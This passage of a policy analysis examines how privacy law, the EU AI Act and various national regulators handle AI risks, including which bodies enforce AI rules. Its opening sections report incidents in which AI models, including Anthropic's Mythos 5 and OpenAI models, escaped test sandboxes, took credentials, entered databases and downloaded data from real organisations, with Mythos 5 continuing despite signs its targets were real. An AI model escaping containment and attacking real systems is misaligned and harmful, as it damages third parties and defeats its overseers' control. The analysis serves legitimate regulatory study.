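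Under the GDPR, the bulk download is the clearest data breach of the four incidents, but Anthropic was more worried about the malicious package, because Mythos 5 continued despite strong signs that its targets were real. If the credentials it took and the database it entered contained nothing about identifiable people, that incident would not count as a personal data breach.

The GDPR's definition of a breach does not require a human attacker. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains this in an analysis of a similar case from July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The law firm adds that the attacked organisation remains the regulated party and can expect scrutiny of its own security.

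The developer might also have duties under the GDPR. If its model copies a customer database, that personal data may end up in the developer's test records. A regulator could argue that the developer is now processing the data without a legal basis. The developer would reply that it never decided to collect the data, and responsibility under the GDPR depends mainly on who decides why and how to use data. Even if the regulator won, the developer's violation would be holding the data, regardless of whether the test was properly sealed off.

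### Duties before harm and after a breach

Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its regulator, starting when it becomes aware of the breach, which can be long after the breach happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. The company identified them on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the reporting deadline had not started for as long as three months. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

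The duty to keep data secure applies before any breach, and it might have helped here. The models got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that did not require a login. A company that took that duty seriously would have fixed some of these. But relying on the duty leaves prevention to every organisation a model might attack, when the developer could have protected all of them by disconnecting one test environment.

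Some other laws apply even when no personal data is involved. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Like the GDPR, it puts the duty to report on the organisation under attack.

The AI Act puts duties on the developer. According to the European Commission, developers of models with systemic risk must consider a model's autonomy and its use in agents when they manage risks. HSF Kramer notes that they must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, though an incident's consequences determine whether it counts as serious. The office's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026.

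Lawyers dispute whether these duties cover what happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible.

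The Commission has treated the incidents as within its remit from the start. Shortly after Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them before going public, Euronext reported. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

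On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

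If the research exemption covers these tests, the AI Act misses a serious case of misalignment for a reason unrelated to privacy. California's SB 53 is clearer on this point because it requires a large developer's risk framework to also cover its internal use of models.

### What happens when researchers count the risks

If privacy law were the main reason legislators overlook capability risk and misalignment, documents specifically about AI should cover these risks much better. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have collected data that allow a rough test of this.

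*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies more than 950 documents from AGORA, the center's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was chosen to classify them after a pilot study compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The model scores each document on 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 that it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 that it describes specific measures, typically in at least a paragraph.

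*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including proposals as well as enacted laws. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
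| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 |

More documents mention privacy than cyberattacks and weapons, but the number describing specific measures is the same for both, at 48. In the appendix, the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons appear under each other's labels, so their figures may also be swapped. If so, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, and 62 describe specific measures against them, more than for privacy.

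Misalignment gets much less coverage. Only 38 of the 684 documents mention an AI system pursuing its own goals, and only ten describe what to do about it. AGORA usually leaves out general laws, such as privacy statutes, unless they contain provisions tailored to AI, so most of these drafters set out to write about AI and still rarely dealt with misalignment.

Capability risk gets more attention, perhaps because so many of the documents concern defence. National security appears in 415 of them, more than any other sector. Officials writing about military AI have an obvious reason to think about weapons and cyberattacks that people drafting consumer privacy bills lack. This fits the idea that a bill's starting point affects which risks it covers, though the study did not test it.

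Hung and colleagues observe that risks with an established place in regulation, such as privacy and system security, tend to get wider coverage. They think legislators find it harder to deal with risks that lack an existing regulatory template. By this account, drafters find privacy easier to write about than misalignment because they have decades of statutes to draw on, not because privacy law distracts them from misalignment.

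The data have serious limits. The count weights every document equally, so a section of a flood-monitoring bill that mentions AI research counts as much as a presidential order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses the vocabulary of governance. It also advises against relying on one category, "governance failure", because the model did not interpret it well enough. A systematic check of the classifications was still under way when the Initiative published its *MIT AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

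*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a smaller study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 laws and other instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average was 0.64. Economic and social risks scored close to zero, and the best coverage of risks from frontier models came from companies' own policies. One person's scores are weak evidence, but they also suggest that the gaps extend far beyond privacy law.

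### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law, separate from the GDPR, but the proposal still had no rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for hiring or credit scoring was high-risk because its maker designed it for that use, while spam filters faced almost no new requirements. This works for a product with one use, but a large language model might both draft poems and rank job applicants, and its developer could say that the model had no particular purpose. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to outside developers since 2020, so the Commission could have known about the problem, but few people outside the field were using such models.

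General-purpose systems first appeared in the Act's text in November 2021, when Slovenia was leading negotiations among governments in the Council. Its draft mostly excluded them. A developer would have had no duties just for selling such a system, and whoever turned it into hiring software would have been responsible for that product.

France reversed this approach when it took over in 2022. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, once the Commission had worked out the details. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so governments negotiated the text before they knew how popular chatbots would become. The text treated a general-purpose system mainly as a component of something else, such as loan software.

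The European Parliament went further in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Its version required developers of "foundation models" to test them and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to democracy and the environment. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December 2023 deal kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models must supply documentation, with some exceptions for open models, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

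### Date, lobbying or legal power?

The EU's 2021 proposal had the same gap even though it was not a data protection law, which rules out the simplest version of the framing argument. Framing in a broader sense may still explain the gap. The Commission borrowed its approach from product safety, which starts from a product's intended purpose, so the proposal left out models without a fixed purpose. Data protection law similarly leaves out dangers that do not involve personal data.

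The AI Act later set separate rules for AI, but they have not solved every problem of this kind. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund argues that EU frameworks for safe AI focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects on society of AI systems that are each lawful. Smuha raised a similar problem five years earlier.

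Legal competence, meaning a body's power to make rules on a subject, explains little about the EU's omission. The proposal and the final Act rested on the same two treaty articles, yet only the final Act regulates general-purpose models. Competence constrains agencies much more. Italy's data protection authority could not have ordered OpenAI to test ChatGPT's hacking ability, and California's privacy agency faced complaints that it had exceeded its mandate even when it stayed close to personal data. An agency's privacy framing determines its legal power, because the statute that makes it a privacy regulator also limits what it can do.

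In the EU, lobbying explains the strength of the rules on general-purpose models better than it explains why the Commission left those models out in 2021. The Commission had already done so when OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha argued against strict rules in 2023, shortly before their governments did. Pressure from business and politicians is a better explanation for the gap in California, because the privacy agency there had proposed a risk assessment for training some generative models and then removed it.

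The date of drafting fits the evidence best, though not perfectly.

| Text | Date | Type | Duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal | April 2021 | AI law | None |
| AIDA, original text | June 2022 | AI act in a privacy bill | None of their own |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | July 2022 | Privacy bill | None of their own |
| AIDA, amended text | November 2023 | AI act in a privacy bill | Assess and reduce risks before release |
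| EU AI Act, final deal | December 2023 | AI law | Documentation, and risk management for the most capable |
| Colorado's first AI act | May 2024 | AI law | No testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Connecticut's SB 1295 | June 2025 | Privacy law | A notice about training data |
| California's privacy regulations | September 2025 | Privacy rules | Risk assessment for a few training uses |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | AI law | Published risk frameworks and incident reports |
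| Canada's Bill C-36 | June 2026 | Privacy bill | None of their own |

The three texts from before ChatGPT have no duties designed for general-purpose models, whatever their legal form. Of the texts from after ChatGPT, three of the four AI acts require developers to address risks from what their models can do, and none of the three privacy texts does. These are hand-picked cases from a few jurisdictions, so the counts prove little on their own. They suggest that legislators first had to notice the risks of general-purpose models, and that privacy statutes were then poorly suited to addressing them.

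AIDA is the most informative of the ten texts because its scope changed between 2022 and 2023 while it remained part of a privacy bill. The minister's amendments added duties for general-purpose systems, which was possible within a privacy bill because AIDA had its own definitions.

Colorado's legislators passed their AI act a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so its date cannot explain its focus on discrimination. An AI act allows legislators to cover other risks, but they still have to choose to do so.

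A narrow privacy bill is also not always a sign that lawmakers overlooked other AI risks. California's privacy agency dealt with hiring software while the legislature wrote SB 53 for frontier models, and the EU has the GDPR alongside the AI Act. A government with both kinds of law can use each for the risks it handles well. Canada's position is more worrying because neither of its 2026 bills would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. But the government had chosen not to replace AIDA with another general AI law, and that choice explains the gap at least as well as a tendency to treat AI as a privacy problem.

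## Privacy authorities and other bodies as AI regulators

The kind of law a government chooses for its AI rules usually determines who enforces them. A privacy statute already has a regulator with investigators and an appeals procedure, so legislators who add a clause on automated decisions have little reason to create another body. This is how California's privacy agency came to write rules on hiring software. The EU built the AI Act on product safety law, so the Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks whether toys and machines on sale are safe.

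Some privacy bills assign enforcement to a body other than the existing privacy authority. AIDA was part of a Canadian privacy bill but would have left enforcement to the industry minister and a commissioner in the minister's department. Bill C-36, a privacy bill, would move oversight of companies from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission.

### What an AI regulator needs

A regulator who reports to the interior minister may hesitate to stop a police force from using facial recognition software that often misidentifies people. Fixed terms, appointment by parliament and a budget that ministers can't cut after an unwelcome decision make it easier for the regulator to act. Independence also matters when the software's user is a company, especially one the government has funded. A regulator whose job includes promoting the AI industry has a conflict of interest even when no minister interferes.

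The expertise a regulator needs depends on the risk. To check a bank's loan software, a regulator needs statisticians who can compare refusal rates between groups and lawyers who know discrimination law. To test whether an AI model can break into a hospital's network, the regulator needs security researchers, a lot of computing power and access to the model, preferably without its usual safeguards. Security researchers who can do this are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than most public bodies can.

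A regulator that finds a danger also needs the legal power to act on it, by demanding documents, imposing fines or taking a product off the market.

These requirements can conflict. A government can set up a team of engineers inside a ministry within months, but the team will answer to a minister. An independent authority may have strong legal powers but no money to hire engineers.

### The case for data protection authorities

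Data protection authorities in the EU are strongest on independence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and the GDPR forbids its members to take instructions from anyone. The CJEU enforced the required independence in 2014, when it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early. Few other regulators have protection that a national parliament can't remove by ordinary law.

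They can also inspect a company's premises, order it to stop using data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities imposed fines of about €1.15 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Ireland accounted for €531 million of this, nearly all of it from one decision against TikTok, so the total is a poor measure of how active the other authorities were.

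A joint inquiry into how organisations handle requests to erase data is a better sign of privacy authorities' reach. EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) reports that 32 authorities took part in 2025 and that 764 organisations responded, from small firms to public bodies. Few regulators have that much practice in asking the same questions across so many industries and countries. A market surveillance authority that has dealt mainly with radio equipment would have to learn to do this.

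Data protection authorities also have experience with impact assessments, which both the GDPR and the AI Act use, though they may have less than the law suggests. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 representatives of these authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. According to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, organisations struggle to identify risks to personal data, particularly from AI, and so carry out very few assessments.

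In July 2024 the EDPB asked governments to give data protection authorities a large part in enforcing the AI Act. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* reports the board's argument that these authorities already had experience of how AI affects fundamental rights. The board wanted them to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, and wanted governments to consider them for other uses that affect people's rights. It also wanted each country to make its data protection authority the single point of contact for the Act. The board was recommending its own members, but its argument about experience is sound for software that makes decisions about people.

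### Too few staff and too many complaints

Most of the authorities that FRA interviewed lacked money and staff even before the AI Act gave any of them new work. Many had to put complaints ahead of their other tasks.

Austria's data protection authority had 53 employees and 19 interns in 2024 for a country of nine million people, according to noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*. It received 3,813 complaints that year, about 53 for each employee and intern, and imposed 62 fines. The interns had to leave after twelve months, so the authority kept losing people it had trained. After a further budget cut for 2026, it announced that it would open investigations on its own initiative only when someone gave it concrete grounds to suspect a serious violation.

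noyb files many complaints itself and was campaigning against the cut, and Austria may be an extreme case, since Germany spends about twice as much per person. But the authority's choice to protect complaint handling would be a poor one for AI. Someone refused a loan may complain, whereas nobody is likely to complain about a dangerous ability that a model has not yet used. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss the second problem entirely.

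AI may also be adding to privacy authorities' workload. Complaints to the EDPS rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. The EDPS linked the rise to the growing use of AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, and many concerned companies and national authorities, which the EDPS does not supervise. People may have been using chatbots to write complaints and sending them to the wrong office. The increase is therefore weak evidence that AI is harming more people, but the EDPS still has to read and answer each complaint.

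The EDPB has little spare capacity to help. Its secretariat had 47 staff and a budget of €8.8 million in 2025, and spent part of its time on 15 court cases. Isabelle Vereecken, who runs it, said staffing no longer matched its needs, despite an increase for 2026. The board hires outside experts for technical work on AI. One wrote a guide to privacy risks in large language models, and another wrote about how to evaluate bias and implement people's data rights in complex algorithms. These subjects suit a data protection authority, but such work would not help it test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

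However, regulators other than privacy authorities also lack staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models at the EU's AI Office had 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. A government that makes another regulator responsible for AI will also have to pay for engineers. More money could fix the staff shortage at a data protection authority, but it would not widen the authority's remit.

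### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act splits enforcement between the EU and its member states. The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since July 2026 it has also supervised many systems built on them. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each country must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use, and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that test some systems before sale (Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

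Which national authority handles a system depends on its use. The text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* sets these defaults:

| Use of the AI system | Enforcer |
|---|---|
| Part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device | The authority that already enforces that law |
| Financial services, such as a bank's loan software | The financial supervisor |
| Policing, border control, the courts and elections | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions |
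| Any use by EU institutions | The EDPS |
| Other high-risk uses, such as hiring | Whichever authority the country chooses |

The Act does not strictly require a country to use its data protection authority. For police systems, a government may choose another body that meets the conditions on independence and appointments in the EU's 2016 directive on police use of data. Legislators insisted on independence there because the state is the user more often than in other parts of the Act.

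The car-loan applicant could have to deal with two regulators. The financial supervisor would check whether the bank's software met the AI Act's requirements, such as testing and human oversight, while the data protection authority would enforce her right to contest the refusal. Each regulator may need information that the other has.

National enforcers can see far more of a high-risk system than a data protection authority normally asks to see. The AI Act entitles them to the developer's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Anyone can complain to them about a breach of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Most of this power is still unused, because the rules for high-risk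 uses such as hiring and policing do not apply until December 2027.

A data protection authority that does not enforce the Act can still obtain a company's AI documents for its own cases. Under the July 2026 amendments, which the European Commission had proposed, it asks the market surveillance authority for the documents, and that body must request them from the company if necessary. This saves the company from answering two regulators, but it also makes a privacy investigation depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority acts.

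### Which bodies governments chose

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both kinds of authority, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Another twelve had drafted a law, made an announcement or named one of the two authorities, and six had named neither.

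A newer survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), mapped 72 bodies in September across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. It found that two thirds of the countries were dividing enforcement among existing regulators. A sixth of its entries rest on secondary sources, and some do not yet appear in the Commission's records, so the June count is the better guide to formal decisions.

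Even that count can mislead, because it includes Denmark, which passed a law in 2025 naming its Agency for Digital Government as an AI regulator. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor. The article covered rules that had just started to apply, including labels for chatbots and manipulated images, so the 2025 law may not have settled who enforces them.

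Most countries did not give data protection authorities the role the EDPB wanted. None of the nine countries made its data protection authority the main enforcer, though Denmark and Malta gave theirs a share of the work. Among the other twelve, only Luxembourg proposed to put its data protection authority in charge. The most common choice was a communications regulator, which is the main or coordinating enforcer, in law or in a proposal, in nine of the 21 countries that had made some progress, including Germany and Sweden. Spain created a new agency for AI, and Poland's lower house voted in June 2026 to create a commission.

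Communications regulators already employ engineers and check products, and industry may find them less threatening than a body with a record of large fines. There is little evidence on which of these advantages persuaded governments to choose them. The choice weakens the idea that a country's privacy regulator is the natural body to enforce AI rules, at least when those rules come in a separate law.

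#### The Netherlands and Italy

The Netherlands came closer to the EDPB's request than most. A draft law of April 2026 would divide enforcement among ten authorities, coordinated by the Data Protection Authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, with the inspectorate as the point of contact. Cabas Arráiz classes the Dutch model as centralised under the Data Protection Authority, but the draft, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, divides enforcement among several authorities.

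The Dutch arrangement pairs a regulator that understands discrimination and surveillance with one that understands technical standards, but it requires more coordination. If a developer sells the same software to banks, hospitals and employers, several authorities may have to agree on what counts as adequate testing.

In October 2025, Italy became the first member state with a national law implementing the AI Act. It made its National Cybersecurity Agency, rather than its data protection authority, the market surveillance authority and point of contact. A second government agency, the Agency for Digital Italy, approves the testing bodies. The data protection authority, the Garante, which had forced OpenAI to change ChatGPT, kept its powers under the GDPR.

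The AI Office supervises the models most likely to help with cyberattacks, so the Italian cybersecurity agency's technical skill is a weaker reason to choose it as a regulator than it might seem. Much of the agency's work will concern systems such as hiring software, where the usual danger is discrimination and the Garante has more relevant experience. The Garante is also more independent, since Parliament elects its members while the cybersecurity agency answers to the prime minister. If Italy wants the agency to supervise police systems as well, it will have trouble showing that the agency meets the Act's conditions on independence.

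### Brazil's data protection authority as coordinator

Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, is separate from its privacy law but would give the leading role to the data protection authority, the ANPD. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

Under the Senate's text, the ANPD would coordinate a national system of regulators. The central bank and the health regulator, for example, would keep responsibility for AI in their own sectors, while the ANPD would write general rules and supervise any activity that has no regulator of its own. The ANPD could therefore oversee hiring software without needing expertise in banking supervision. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation, the same ceiling as in Brazil's data protection law.

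Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has some experience with AI developers. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object. The ANPD has also gained independence. It began as part of the president's office, became a separate body in 2022, and became a regulatory agency under a provisional measure the president issued in September 2025.

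General-purpose models would be the harder part of the job for Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD. The Senate's text requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk before release. The ANPD would therefore have a legal power over capability risk that European data protection authorities lack. Its main problem would be finding people able to check the developers' work.

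### South Korea's two enforcers

South Korea has separate laws and regulators for AI and privacy. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act requires safeguards for high-impact uses such as hiring and loans, labels for AI-generated content, and risk management for models trained with very large amounts of computing. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces the privacy law. Since March 2024, that law has allowed people to refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them.

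The ministry's remit covers dangers that involve no personal data, but the ministry is in a weak position to enforce the Act. It also promotes the Korean AI industry, which is one of the Act's purposes. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

In August 2025 South Korea's privacy commission fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data breach, more than 4,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. A Korean developer could therefore face a much larger fine for leaking its users' chats than for ignoring its duties on the risks of a powerful model. The commission also acts quickly. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the commission's recommendation.

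### What AI security institutes can do

Some governments have set up a different kind of body with the technical skill that privacy regulators lack. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test frontier models, sometimes before release, to see whether the models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, or evade human control. The researchers can also draw on the security services, which have information about weapons and hacking that no data protection authority would be allowed to see.

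The British government created the AI Security Institute without statutory powers. The institute depends on companies for access to their models and cannot fine a company or stop a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements. Companies have had reasons to cooperate, since they get free expert testing and some goodwill from government. But a company that expects bad results can refuse, or give the testers too little time.

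Both bodies sit inside government departments that also want their countries' AI industries to grow. This matters less for a laboratory than for a regulator, as long as the laboratory can publish what it finds. If a minister can withhold unfavorable results, the public may hear only about the models that did well.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining the two. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, bring in outside experts to help, and fine the developer. It is part of the Commission, so it is less independent than a data protection authority, and its evaluation unit is small for the number of models it has to cover.

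A government could instead ask a security institute to test models for its data protection authority. That would help the authority with some risks, such as a chatbot revealing personal data from its training, but the authority could not act on a finding that a model writes working malware.
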